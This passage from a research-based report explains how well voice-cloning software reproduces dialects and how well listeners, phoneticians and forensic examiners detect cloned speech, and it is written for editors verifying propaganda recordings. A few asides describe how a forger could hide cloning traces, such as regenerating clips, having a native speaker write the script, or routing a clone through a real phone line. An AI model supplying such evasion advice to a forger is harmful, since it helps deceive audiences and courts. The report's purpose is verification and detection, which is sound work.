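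The clones did better than the ready-made accents. Another 250 people compared clones with recordings of the real speakers and rated how accurately each clone reproduced the accent, from 1% to 100%. Speechify averaged 69% and ElevenLabs 78.5%, with little difference between accents. ElevenLabs had the more convincing clones even though its ready-made accents were less convincing, which suggests that a sample of a real speaker can supply an accent that the service's own voices lack. The ratings reflect people's impressions and don't measure what share of the sounds were right. "African" and "Indian" are also such broad labels that a listener and a speaker who shared one might have had very different accents.

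The researchers also cloned the voices of 26 people and interviewed them about the results. Eight felt Speechify had neutralised their accents, and five said it had given them the wrong accent. Six thought ElevenLabs had exaggerated their accents, while eight could not tell their ElevenLabs clone from their own recording. One of those eight had stumbled over a word, and the clone "perfectly fumbled its speech as well".

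Michel and colleagues tested 2024 versions of the services. Their participants read set English texts aloud, so the study did not cover dialect vocabulary, grammar or ordinary conversation.

A more recent experiment shows how much the result can depend on the accent. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) recorded one man and one woman each from Scotland and Australia. They cloned the voices with two open text-to-speech systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT. They also used SPARC, a voice conversion system that rebuilds speech from estimated movements of the tongue and lips. SPARC received the speaker's own recording of each sentence, so it had the right accent to work from. After exclusions, 47 listeners from the speakers' regions rated on a five-point scale how close each clone's accent was to the original.

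| Speaker | F5-TTS | MaskGCT | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish woman | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Scottish man | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Australian woman | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Australian man | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

For the Scottish speakers, SPARC, which started from real Scottish speech, did far better than the two systems that started from text. The Australian ratings seem to contradict this, but SPARC badly distorted the Australian woman's voice, which scored only 1.1 for similarity to the real one. That distortion may have affected the accent ratings, because listeners found it hard to judge accent and voice separately, as they had been told to. When asked to mark the syllables where the accent differed, they marked fewer in SPARC's output than in the other systems' output for all four speakers.

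The experiment is small, and the listeners agreed only modestly about which syllables were wrong. They also never rated a second genuine recording of the same sentence, which would probably have scored less than a perfect 5. The experiment is mainly useful for confirming that cloning software can largely preserve a real speaker's accent. The ratings neither prove nor rule out the assumption in the earlier worked example that the software preserves it completely.

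Listeners in these comparisons always had the original as well as the clone. An editor with a disputed clip has no genuine recording of the same sentence, and the comparisons don't show whether people notice a wrong accent without one.

### Systems built for dialects

Developers have begun to train software specifically on dialects. Chen and colleagues trained Habibi on standard Arabic and 11 regional varieties, and tested it on seven of the 12. For each of the seven, 10 to 20 paid native speakers rated out of 5 how accurately Habibi and a test version of ElevenLabs' third-generation model pronounced the dialect.

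| Variety | Habibi's training data (hours) | Habibi | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 922 | 4.24 | 4.12 |
| Saudi | 249 | 3.58 | 3.70 |
| Emirati | 112 | 4.06 | 4.01 |
| Moroccan | 82 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| Algerian | 73 | 3.90 | 3.79 |
| Iraqi | 71 | 4.21 | 3.97 |
| Egyptian | 62 | 3.92 | 4.21 |

Most of these scores are good but not perfect, and the two systems are close. More data did not always produce a better accent. Habibi had over three times as much Saudi speech as Iraqi, but its Saudi accent scored much lower. This is possibly because "Saudi" covers several varieties, and a listener from Riyadh may mark down a good Jeddah accent. Chen and colleagues used only one voice for each variety except Saudi. Their listeners also did not rate any genuine speech, so we don't know what a real Moroccan speaker would have scored.

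The table has no row for Levantine Arabic, which includes the dialects of Suwayda and Damascus. Habibi's developers had only 8.3 hours of Levantine speech, more than half of it from a Jordanian collection, and did not test the system's Levantine output. A commercial company may have far more recordings. But if a system learns "Levantine" as one category, little in its training would lead it to keep Suwayda's *q* distinct from the glottal stop used in Damascus.

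Chinese developers have more material to work with. Li and colleagues gave PilotTTS another 16,000 hours of training on 14 dialects. In their listening test, a sentence failed if more than 10% of its pronunciation did not belong to the target dialect. The pass rate was 91.8% when the voice sample was in the same dialect, 86.5% when it was in Mandarin, and 85.4% when it was in a different dialect. This pass mark is lenient for forensic purposes, since a 60-syllable clip could pass with six wrong syllables. The developers left other systems out of the comparison because they thought the ratings depended too much on the individual listener, which is also a reason to treat their own scores with caution.

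The result with Mandarin samples is the most troubling for anyone who checks propaganda, because it means that software can make a cloned voice speak a dialect that the person doesn't use in the sample. With an equally good Arabic system, a forger who had only formal sermons could produce a relaxed conversation in the cleric's voice. But the dialect would be the software's general version, which might differ from the cleric's own.

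Quality varies even within one system. For *Voxlect* (2025), native speakers rated speech that the CosyVoice 2 system produced in five Chinese dialects. They scored Cantonese highest and the Tianjin dialect lowest. This was an informal check, since the raters were colleagues of the researchers.

There is much less evidence for smaller languages and dialects. *DiaMoE-TTS* (2025) lists scarce recordings, inconsistent spelling and the difficulty of converting dialect text into pronunciation as obstacles, and its developers get round the spelling by writing the sounds in a phonetic alphabet. Habibi's training data included only 4.2 hours of Sudanese Arabic. Developers don't always measure the accent. *LLM-to-Speech* (2026) describes an Egyptian model adapted from one that mainly covered standard and Gulf Arabic. It measures how well a program could transcribe the speech and how closely the voice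 matched the sample, but not whether an Egyptian would accept the accent.

### Errors that will probably last

Clones will probably get fewer individual sounds wrong wherever developers can find enough recordings. PilotTTS went from speaking Mandarin regardless of the sample to passing about nine times in ten. As these errors become rarer, a mismatch becomes weaker evidence of cloning. The earlier worked example assumed that text-to-speech clones produce a mismatch 40% of the time and genuine recordings 5%, a likelihood ratio of 8. If clones of a well-covered dialect produced one only 8.2% of the time, as often as PilotTTS failed its easiest test, the ratio would fall to about 1.6.

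A forger who knows the dialect can reduce the errors further by generating the same script several times and publishing a good version, since the latest systems vary their output at random. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of a noticeable mistake, there would be only about a 1% chance that five attempts all contained one. Retrying doesn't help with a mistake that the software makes every time, such as a glottal stop in a village name that locals pronounce with *q*. Errors in local names and in dialects with few recordings should therefore last longest.

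Sentence melody will probably improve more slowly than individual sounds, because ordinary spelling hardly records it. Melody also contributes a good deal to an accent. *FAC-FACodec* (2025) describes software that gives foreign speakers of English more American sounds but keeps their original melody. An automatic accent classifier rated the results as much less American than those of two systems that also changed the melody. None of the dialect tests above scored melody separately, so nobody yet knows how often clones get it wrong. Melody is also hard for experts to use as evidence, because it changes when a speaker is angry, reading aloud or on a bad line.

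A speaker's personal mixture of features may be even harder to copy. The cleric with a Damascene mother might use *q* with his brother and a glottal stop with his cousins. A few seconds of speech would not reveal that pattern, and Sun and colleagues note that speech software tends to drift towards the average of the speakers it was trained on. An expert can use this weakness to identify a clone only if she has heard enough of the cleric's private conversation to know the pattern herself.

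When software clones a voice from a sample in one language and makes it speak another, the accent of the first language often carries over. Developers are getting better at removing this accent, which they usually treat as a defect because viewers of dubbed films want to hear native speech. *Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech* (Li, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Netflix researchers in which native speakers' ratings of the foreign accent fell from 4.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) reports that making the speech more native usually makes the voice less like the target's, and that its method reduced this loss in tests with four open systems. The method in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (Yang and Hansen, 2026) also removed accents while largely keeping the speakers'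 voices.

Such corrections can make a clone less faithful. A cleric who speaks English with a strong Arabic accent should have that accent in a genuine recording, so flawless English would be suspicious. Arabic speakers also switch varieties within a speech, for example from dialect to formal Arabic when they quote scripture. Habibi's developers assigned each test sentence to one variety, so their scores don't measure whether Habibi can change qaf from a glottal stop to *q* and back within a sentence.

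### Mistakes in the script

A text-to-speech clone normally reads out the script it is given, so its vocabulary and grammar come from the script, not the voice software. If the cleric in a clip wrongly uses an Egyptian word for "not", the error probably came from the person or chatbot that wrote the line. Better voice software won't correct it, but a native speaker who edits the script will, and so will a language model that handles the dialect well.

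Muhammad Shehada objected to the name *al-Jihad al-Islami* in the al-Ahli call. His objection was about wording, so even if he was right, it would not suggest that software had produced the voices.

An expert can separate errors in wording from errors in pronunciation by first reading an accurate transcript in the original language, made by someone who knows the dialect, and then judging the pronunciation from the audio. If the wording is perfect Suwayda dialect but the pronunciation of qaf keeps changing for no apparent reason, the recording might be a text-to-speech clone with a well-written script, although a Suwayda man who has lived in Damascus might sound the same. If the pronunciation is consistently local but the wording is not, a local person may have read an outsider's script, with or without voice conversion afterwards.

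## Do listeners who know a dialect detect clones that speak it?

Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, tested whether listeners find it easier to tell a person from a machine when the voice speaks a dialect they know.

### Scottish listeners and Dundonian voices

In *Eh? Aye!* (2025), Kirk asked 100 people, most of them Scottish, and 100 people from southern and eastern England to label voices as human or AI. Some voices spoke Scottish Standard English and others Dundonian, the Scots dialect of Dundee. According to Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects*, one of the six phrases was "The dog had five puppies", or "The doag had fev puppies" in Dundonian.

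The Scottish group did better than chance, and their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two varieties. Their response bias did differ, as they leaned towards "human" mainly when the voice spoke Dundonian. The English group was less sensitive overall and leaned towards "human" more evenly across the two varieties. The regional dialect therefore made Scottish listeners more willing to accept a voice as human, but not noticeably better at judging it.

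The university reports that Scottish participants correctly identified genuine voices 57% of the time and English participants 52%. These figures are probably for overall accuracy, because if the English group had accepted only 52% of the genuine voices, they could hardly have had a bias towards "human" unless they were worse than chance at telling the voices apart. If the figures are for overall accuracy, d′ was roughly 0.35 for the Scottish group and 0.1 for the English group, compared with 1.53 for the woman in the invented test at the start.

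The way Kirk made the AI voices limits what the experiment can show about dialect. According to Kirk's task description, the listeners heard natural recordings of male speakers, and each speaker had "also been given a new AI voice". The university also says that Kirk processed recordings with AI software. This amounts to voice conversion, which largely keeps the source speaker's pronunciation. The pronunciation in the AI clips was therefore probably real Dundonian, and even a listener who knew the dialect perfectly would have found few mistakes in it.

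Local people would have had more to notice in clones made with text-to-speech software that mispronounced Dundonian. Listeners also weren't asked whether a voice belonged to a particular man, which is what an editor with a clip of a named cleric wants to know. Most of the listeners were Scottish, but someone from Glasgow or Inverness may know Dundonian only slightly.

### Why a local accent sounds human

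Kirk's explanation is that people who speak a regional dialect rarely hear it from a machine and often find that machines don't understand them. They therefore have no reason to expect a machine to speak like them, he told DIGIT, a technology news site.

Some American listeners had given much the same reason unprompted. For *Better Be Computer or I’m Dumb* (2024), Warren, Tucker and colleagues recruited 1,212 native English speakers in the United States. Each heard 20 clips, labelled them human or computer-generated, and wrote down anything that affected the decision. One participant wrote, "The accent gives it away", but began to doubt this after hearing an Irish voice later in the test. Another did not believe a computer could imitate a speech disorder.

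Warren and colleagues took the clips from three collections that developers use to build detectors. Three people judged each clip. The majority missed 38%, 33% and 24% of the fakes in the three collections, but mistook only 23%, 15% and 3% of the genuine recordings for fakes. When listeners based their answer on speaking style, the category that included accent, they did little better than guessing on the fakes. The researchers did not report separate figures for accent.

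The same listeners sometimes heard a fault and explained it away. One thought a fake was a person reading through a filter, and another blamed the recording. This mistake is easy to make with propaganda presented as a leaked phone call, because people expect such calls to sound bad.

A belief about technology may not be the whole explanation, because familiarity alone may make a voice sound more human. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that native English speakers living in the UK judged British voices more likely to be human than American ones, whether or not the voices were real. Software does not neglect Southern British English, so the listeners had little reason to think a machine couldn't speak it.

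*CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ratings of English accents. Listeners did not rate genuine recordings as more natural when the speaker shared their accent, but they did favor their own accent when the comparison also included synthetic speech. They may rate synthetic speech more leniently when it has their accent. But most of the listeners were American, and the software may simply have produced better American speech.

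Accent can also affect whether people trust a voice they know is artificial. Liu, Bradshaw and Chodroff, in *AI-ccent judgements*, told 20 British and 20 American listeners that all 16 voices they would hear were AI-generated. The listeners still rated the Yorkshire voices the most trustworthy and the southern British ones the most professional. Each accent had only four voices, so one pleasant voice could have raised an accent's score. But the ratings fit familiar British stereotypes, and listeners' comments suggested that they used much the same qualities to judge how human a voice was. Someone may therefore believe a recording of a cleric is authentic just because the cleric's rural accent sounds honest to them.

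### Warning people that software can speak their dialect

If listeners accept dialect clones because they underestimate the software, telling them what it can do should help. Kirk (2026) tested this in two experiments with 150 people each, reported in *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*. MINDSET stands for Minority, Indigenous, Non-standard, and Dialect-Shaped Expectations of Technology.

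In the first experiment, telling listeners that AI can authentically produce Scottish accents and dialects significantly reduced the number of "human" answers. In the second, a general warning about the danger of AI deception had no measurable effect on its own, but it worked when Kirk combined it with the information about dialects, apparently because people needed a specific reason to doubt a familiar voice.

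But according to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, the messages made the participants, who were all Scottish, more cautious without making them any better at telling the two kinds of voice apart. To see why the difference matters, suppose a listener has a d′ of 0.35, leans moderately towards "human", and loses that lean after reading the message.

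| | AI voices she calls AI | Genuine voices she calls AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 45% | 32% |
| After the message | 57% | 43% |

She now catches 12 more fakes in every hundred and wrongly rejects 11 more genuine voices, so her overall accuracy stays at about 57%. Before the message, she was about 1.4 times as likely to answer "AI" for a fake as for a genuine voice. Afterwards, that likelihood ratio is about 1.3, because she answers "AI" more readily.

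Kirk accepts that awareness campaigns might lead people to mistake a genuine call from their bank for an AI voice, but he thinks preventing fraud is worth that risk. A customer who hangs up on a real bank employee can ring back. But an editor can't assume that more suspicion is better, because rejecting a genuine recording of a commander ordering an attack may suppress evidence of a crime.

### Falling trust in genuine recordings

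Many listeners may already have become more suspicious. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online listening game with newer fakes. Players heard one English clip per round, called it real or fake, and immediately learned the right answer. About half of the clips were genuine, and the game chose difficult fakes more often than easy ones. The new version collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people and covered 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems, up from 13 in 2021.

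The first, second and last rows below are the researchers' figures. The other two follow from them.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that players recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips that players recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Likelihood ratio of the answer "fake" | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the reference detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech, but their figures don't support their other conclusion, that people have not become worse at hearing traces of synthesis. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more genuine clips. Had they still been as good at telling fake from genuine speech as in 2021, players who accepted 64.1% of genuine speech would have caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71.2%, so they had also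 become worse at telling the two apart.

The fall in trust may have other causes. The genuine clips in the 2026 game came from three collections, two of which appeared after 2021, and some of the new recordings may sound more artificial. The players were different volunteers, and nobody knows how many had taken part before.

People also doubted genuine recordings more when they heard them alongside better fakes. In October 2024, Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 genuine recordings to two groups of 50 people. One group heard them mixed with voices invented by ElevenLabs' software and accepted 81% of the genuine recordings as human. The other group heard them mixed with more convincing clones of real people and accepted only 62%. The tests took place on the same day, so a general loss of trust over the years can't explain the difference. The same effect may explain part of the decline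 between 2021 and 2026.

Whatever the cause, a listener's claim that a clip sounds fake gives a verification team weaker evidence than it did in 2021. More people will also be ready to believe a politician who disowns a real recording.

Not all listeners lean towards "fake". Kirk's, Warren's and Lavan's listeners leaned towards "human" in at least some of their tests, while the 2026 players leaned slightly towards "fake". Warren and his colleagues avoided the word "deepfake" and gave no feedback, whereas Müller and Choong's players knew they were looking for deepfakes and saw every mistake they made. Being asked by an editor whether a clip is real is probably closer to the players' situation than coming across the clip on Telegram is.

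### Better software and a better detector

In the 2026 game, the share of fakes that players recognised varied widely between types of system. Players recognised 76.8% of the fakes from flow-matching systems, which include F5-TTS, the software that had trouble with Scottish accents. They recognised 65.9% of those from systems that generate speech in small pieces, much as a chatbot generates text, and 61.3% of those from commercial services.

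A forger can easily use those commercial services. For clips made with them, a player's answer of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 (61.3/35.9). An editor who thought a clip was 50% likely to be fake would raise her estimate to 63% after one such answer.

Listeners did even worse in Lavan and colleagues' study. The researchers made clones with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech per person. Listeners called 58% of the clones human, compared with 62% of the real recordings, and their d′ was 0.10, not significantly better than guessing. In a further experiment with all three kinds of voice, their d′ was 0.13. The researchers had regenerated clips with obvious faults and removed breaths and background noise from both the clones and the real recordings. This made the task harder, but a forger can also discard bad clips.

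The reference detector in the 2026 game scored 94.5% overall, far better than the players. It exceeded 99% on four of the ten families of systems, but scored only 83.7% on systems that build speech piece by piece and 84.7% on diffusion systems, both modern types. The researchers trained it on a mixture of public and internal data, and they warn that detectors often perform poorly on systems missing from their training data. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.

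Other detectors have compared less well with people. Warren and colleagues trained four common models and compared them with the listeners in their study. On one collection, the models flagged an average of 28% of the genuine clips as fake, while the listeners' majority vote flagged 15%. A newsroom can't assume that the detector it buys will perform as well as Müller and Choong's.

### Is it an advantage to be a native speaker?

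Studies disagree about whether people detect fakes better in their own language. Sun and colleagues note that native English speakers did better than other players in the 2021 game. Native speakers had no significant advantage in the 2026 version.

*Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese. The listeners were right 59% of the time overall, and significantly more often in their native language. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 people in English and Mandarin. Listeners caught 73% of the fakes, and the study found no difference between the two languages. It compared one language with another, so it doesn't show whether native speakers do better than non-native speakers.

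The results may be compatible, because understanding a language may help a good deal while having grown up with it may add little. People who play a listening game in English probably know English well even if they grew up speaking German. A typical Spanish speaker knows no Japanese, so he can't tell a strange pause from a normal one. The advantage in the 2021 game could also have depended on older software, which perhaps made mistakes that native speakers were quicker to notice.

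None of these comparisons measures knowledge of a dialect, since a Glaswegian and a Texan both count as native speakers of English. Kirk's experiments come closest. His Scottish listeners did better with Scottish voices than his English listeners did, but the difference was about five percentage points between two separately recruited groups.

This is much smaller than the advantage Nigerian listeners had in identifying the accent of their own first language, which people learn to hear by growing up with the language. Growing up in Dundee teaches someone how Dundonians talk, but not how to recognize a machine that copies their vowels correctly.

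People who fake an accent make mistakes with the accent itself. A University of Cambridge study of accents in Britain and Ireland found that cultural groups differed in how well they detected such fakes. Local listeners may therefore be better at detecting an actor, or software that gets the dialect wrong, than a converted recording of a local speaker.

### Practice and confidence

In Müller and Choong's game, players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds. Those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time, and scores stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Part of that small gain may have come from weaker players quitting rather than from practice. Only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50.

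Mai and colleagues found that hearing examples of fake speech beforehand made listeners only slightly better at detecting it. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but didn't improve their answers. Years of phonetic training might help more.

Listeners also can't rely on their own certainty. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of voices in phone scams, found that people were often moderately or highly confident when they were wrong. An editor therefore has reason to be wary of relying on the judgment of the most confident of five local listeners.

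### Finding one cloned sentence

All the tests so far asked listeners to judge whole clips, but a forger may insert a cloned sentence into a genuine speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 native English speakers in the United States to mark any part of a recording that sounded artificial. The listeners heard 20 clips with everyday background noise. Five were authentic, five were entirely synthetic, and ten mixed authentic speech with up to three synthetic sections.

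The researchers divided each clip into windows of a fifth of a second and checked whether the listener had marked each one. In the mixed clips, listeners marked 29.3% of the synthetic windows and 11.4% of the genuine ones, so they were about 2.6 times as likely to mark a synthetic window. Their marks are some help to an examiner deciding where to look first, but listeners missed most of the inserted speech.

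In entirely synthetic clips, listeners marked only 8.3% of the windows. Erscoi and Kinnunen call this below chance, but that makes the result sound worse than it was, because participants could mark either a single moment or a longer stretch. Someone who was sure that a whole clip was fake might have marked only two odd words, leaving almost every window unmarked. When the researchers combined the listeners' marks, the group detected synthetic speech in all five entirely synthetic clips but classified them as only partly synthetic.

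Listeners also rated synthetic speech lower for overall quality than genuine speech, even though they failed to identify most of it as synthetic. A listener's complaint that a voice sounds flat or mechanical may therefore be some evidence that it is synthetic, even when she judges it genuine. The experiment used only 20 clips, too few to show how far an editor could rely on such complaints.

About half of the clips were labeled as coming from a verified source. The label had no reliable effect on accuracy, and neither did telling people that a malicious group was targeting the platform. But all the participants knew they were listening for artificial speech. A trusted channel's name might have more influence on social media users, who usually aren't listening for it.

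Listeners are also more distracted in ordinary life than in experiments. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) played real and cloned newsreaders' voices to 30 people. A simple memory task did not generally make them worse at spotting the clones, and watching related news footage while listening made them better. These results suggest that scrolling while hearing a clip may not make people worse at detecting a clone, but the study was small and its participants knew that some voices were fake.

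### Ordinary listeners, unfamiliar speakers

Most participants in these experiments were paid online volunteers, players of a public game or other members of the public, not dialectologists. Any selection was based on where they lived or which language they spoke. Their results are good evidence of what happens when an editor asks a colleague from the right region whether a clip sounds real, but much weaker evidence of how well a specialist would do after replaying a clip 50 times and comparing each qaf with published descriptions of the dialect.

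The participants' task also differed from a dialectologist's. They had to say whether a voice was human, usually after hearing a sentence or two. A dialectologist would more naturally ask whether the speech contains anything that a man from Suwayda wouldn't say. She can point to any such feature, and others can check it. But if she finds none, these experiments give her little reason to conclude that the voice is human. The better the dialect, the more careful she has to be about drawing that conclusion, because Kirk's listeners were most likely to judge a voice human when it spoke a regional dialect.

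Someone who knows the supposed speaker might do better than someone who knows only his dialect, but the evidence is thin. In one experiment that Gohsen and colleagues review, Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor and played the clone to people who knew his voice. They recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. They could also answer "no idea", so that figure isn't directly comparable with guessing between two answers.

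A study at the universities of York and Southampton may provide better evidence. Members of the public will compare genuine recordings of the actor Michael Caine with an officially licensed ElevenLabs clone of his voice, according to the University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026). The researchers, led by Ben Gibb-Reid and Jennifer Williams, will look for linguistic features that reveal the clone. The university's August announcement described the plan but gave no results. Many British listeners know both Caine's accent and his way of using it, so the study could test whether people notice when a clone speaks the right dialect but not quite as Caine would, which was not possible with Kirk's unnamed Dundonians.

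## Does phonetic training reveal clones that other listeners miss?

Phoneticians study how people produce individual speech sounds. The listeners in the previous experiments mostly heard a clip and gave an answer, but a phonetician can replay each sound, look at it on a spectrogram and measure it.

### What a phonetician examines

A phonetician measures the formants of a vowel. The lowest formant falls as the tongue rises, the second rises as the tongue moves forward, and rounding the lips usually lowers the third. From these measurements she can report that the speaker's tongue was probably further back in *father* than is usual for the man named as the speaker. Others can check this more easily than a remark that he sounds odd. In a consonant such as *t* or *k*, she looks for the burst of air at the release, which lasts about a hundredth of a second.

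The phonetician also follows the formants from one sound to the next. The tongue takes time to move, so a sudden jump in the formants can be a sign of synthesis. Keaton, Khanjani and colleagues (2026) report 99.9% precision for a detector built on this principle in *Linguistically Augmented Audio Speech Data (LinguAS)*, so almost every clip it called fake was fake. That figure doesn't measure how many fakes it missed. Over longer stretches of speech, she listens to pitch, pauses, breathing and voice quality, such as whether the voice is creaky or breathy.

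Some of what she finds, such as a pause in the middle of a word or a breath that doesn't match the voice, would be evidence of synthesis or editing in anybody's speech. Other findings matter only because the named man, or people from his region, speak differently. For example, the recording might lack a Suwayda cleric's *q* or a speaker's habit of ending sentences in a creaky voice. To notice that such a feature is missing, she needs genuine recordings of him or a good knowledge of his dialect. Like any dialect mismatch, its absence could mean that the speaker is either a different person or a clone.

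Most automatic detectors check only for general signs of synthetic speech. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, research has not found a single acoustic signature of such speech, and the relevant question may instead be whether a clip is a clone of one particular speaker.

### Forensic examiners put to the test

*Spoofed speech from the perspective of a forensic phonetician* (Kirchhübel and Brown, 2022) reports an early test in which one experienced phonetician evaluated 300 clips of genuine and fake English. Half the clips came from a 2015 collection for testing detectors and half from its 2019 successor. According to *Spoofed Samples* (Brown, Fairclough and Kirchhübel), the fakes came from techniques that had caused automatic systems particular trouble. One speech synthesis method stood out because its clips had many of the characteristics of natural speech. But the phonetician had no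 trouble with methods that had defeated automatic systems.

The automatic systems had a different task, which helps to explain the contrast. One of the chosen techniques had raised a speaker verification system's equal error rate to 57.73%, so the system tended to score the fakes as more like the target than the target's own recordings. Such a system checks a speaker's identity, as a bank might with a caller, and doesn't look for signs of synthesis as the phonetician did. The phonetician's success is now mainly of historical interest, because the clips were short read sentences that predate the current commercial cloning services.

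In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested newer clones on two of the three people who then did routine forensic speaker comparison in the Czech Republic. The researchers cloned nine English-speaking and four Czech public figures with YourTTS, an open system from 2022, and the 2024 version of ElevenLabs. Each recording had four sentences and was either genuine, entirely synthetic, or genuine except for one synthetic sentence. The examiners first listened through headphones, without their usual tools or a reference recording of the real speaker, and labelled each sentence genuine or synthetic.

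In the entirely synthetic recordings, the examiners recognised 94% of the YourTTS sentences in English and 84% in Czech, but only 65% of the ElevenLabs sentences in English and 63% in Czech. Ordinary players of Müller and Choong's listening game recognised a similar share of commercial fakes, 61.3%, although they heard different clips. The examiners work in Czech, so a poor grasp of English can't fully explain their difficulty with ElevenLabs.

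The averages conceal a large difference between the two examiners. These are their results for ElevenLabs clones in Czech, with the entirely and partly synthetic recordings added together, and for all the genuine Czech sentences they heard:

| | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs sentences labelled synthetic | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Genuine sentences labelled synthetic | 1 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

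When examiner A said "synthetic", the likelihood ratio in favour of an ElevenLabs clone was 10, compared with only 1.6 for examiner B. But "genuine" from B was good evidence of a real voice, because B never said it of an ElevenLabs sentence, whereas A called most of the clones genuine. An editor who knew their records could learn something from either examiner, but could not tell which answers to trust from their qualifications alone. These ratios come from only four speakers, and one more false alarm by A would have halved A's ratio to 5.

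Neither examiner was highly certain of any wrong answer in Czech, and they had marked 44 of their 46 errors as uncertain. The task forced them to choose, whereas in casework they can decline to give an opinion. Being able to decline protects a court only if examiners are noticeably more certain when they are right than when they are wrong, and a count of errors doesn't measure that difference.

Malinka and colleagues compared the examiners with 82 non-experts who had heard the same English recordings. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of synthetic sentences a listener finds with the share of the listener's "synthetic" answers that are right. On entirely synthetic ElevenLabs recordings, the examiners scored 0.79 and the non-experts 0.48, which correspond to finding 65% and about 32% of the synthetic sentences. But these recordings contain no genuine sentences to mislabel, so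 anyone who says "synthetic" more readily will score higher. Some of the examiners' advantage could therefore be response bias rather than sensitivity.

False alarms do lower the scores on the partly synthetic recordings, where the examiners' advantage almost disappeared. On ElevenLabs, the examiners scored 0.35 and the non-experts 0.29. On YourTTS, the examiners did worse, scoring 0.68 to the non-experts' 0.90. The examiners' scores imply that, for each system, they labelled about 15 of the 54 genuine sentences around the clones synthetic. They detected 7 of the 18 inserted ElevenLabs sentences, so they were only about 1.4 times as likely to label one of these synthetic as they were a genuine sentence next to it.

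Examiner A then analysed the 20 Czech recordings again with the usual forensic tools and a separate genuine recording of each speaker. A knew that some of the recordings were synthetic, but not which ones, and had instructions to consider that possibility. This time A flagged all eight YourTTS recordings, three of the eight ElevenLabs recordings and none of the four genuine recordings as possibly synthetic.

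One of the missed clones had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, more than four semitones above the genuine recording's 88 hertz. A man's pitch also rises when he is excited or talking over noise, so the difference was not conclusive. The speaker comparison software gave that clone a likelihood ratio of 32.7 in favour of the real speaker. Listening sometimes corrected the software. In one partly synthetic YourTTS recording, A noticed a fault between 13 and 17 seconds and raised the possibility of synthesis, despite a likelihood ratio of 215 for the whole recording.

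This is the best available test of practising examiners, but it covers only two people and one set of working methods. The ElevenLabs clones were also two years old when the study appeared, so current ones may be harder to recognise.

### A checklist of general signs

To help other people spot fakes, two linguists at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) listened to 344 real and fake clips and chose five cues: unusual pitch, misplaced pauses, missing or exaggerated consonant bursts, odd breathing and poor audio quality. The university's training project, CISAAD, explains these cues in a video series, *Audio Cues for Detecting Deepfakes*, which also reminds viewers that variation in speech is normal.

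Keaton and colleagues tested how useful the cues are by having three linguists mark which of the five sounded wrong in each of more than 800 English clips. A simple statistical model given only these yes-or-no marks caught 69.7% of the fakes in a test set and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the genuine clips, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Without the audio-quality mark, it caught 53.9% and wrongly flagged 12.3%, a ratio of about 4.4. Removing any one of the four speech cues instead left the original rates unchanged. The speech cues together therefore carried some information, but audio quality was the only cue whose removal made the model less accurate.

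That result partly reflects what the researchers counted as fake. Of the 466 fakes, 103 were replayed recordings of real people and 82 were human impersonators, so about 40% contained no synthetic speech. Replaying a recording can make it sound muffled or echoing, so the audio quality mark may reflect the effects of loudspeakers as well as cloning software. Most of the cloning systems dated from 2022 or earlier. Keaton and colleagues don't say whether the linguists knew which clips were fake. The three linguists disagreed only four times in the whole collection, which is surprisingly rare for judgements that the researchers call impressionistic.

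Poor audio quality is a weak warning sign in a leaked phone call, which would sound bad anyway, and a fake can even sound too good for a phone line. IAFPA (2025), the book of abstracts from an international forensic phonetics conference, includes a study by Lina Almeida, Amelia Gully and Paul Foulkes of five Portuguese men. They recorded the men's conversations by phone, Zoom and WhatsApp, then ran the recordings through voice conversion software from 2022. The converted phone calls contained energy above the range of a phone line and had unnaturally clear formants. The researchers also found differences in the *t* and in the nasal vowels of European Portuguese. A forger could remove the high-frequency energy by playing the clone down a real phone line, which would also make the finer differences harder to measure.

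Teaching people the cues has not yet made them better at detecting fakes. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024) tested students before and after a 15- to 20-minute lesson, with about a month between each stage. A control group read an article about deepfakes instead. Both groups judged the same 20 clips each time, 16 of them fake, and could answer "unsure".

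| Change in accuracy | Lesson on the cues (99 students) | Article only (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All clips | +1 point | +4 points |
| Real clips | +3 points | +10 points |
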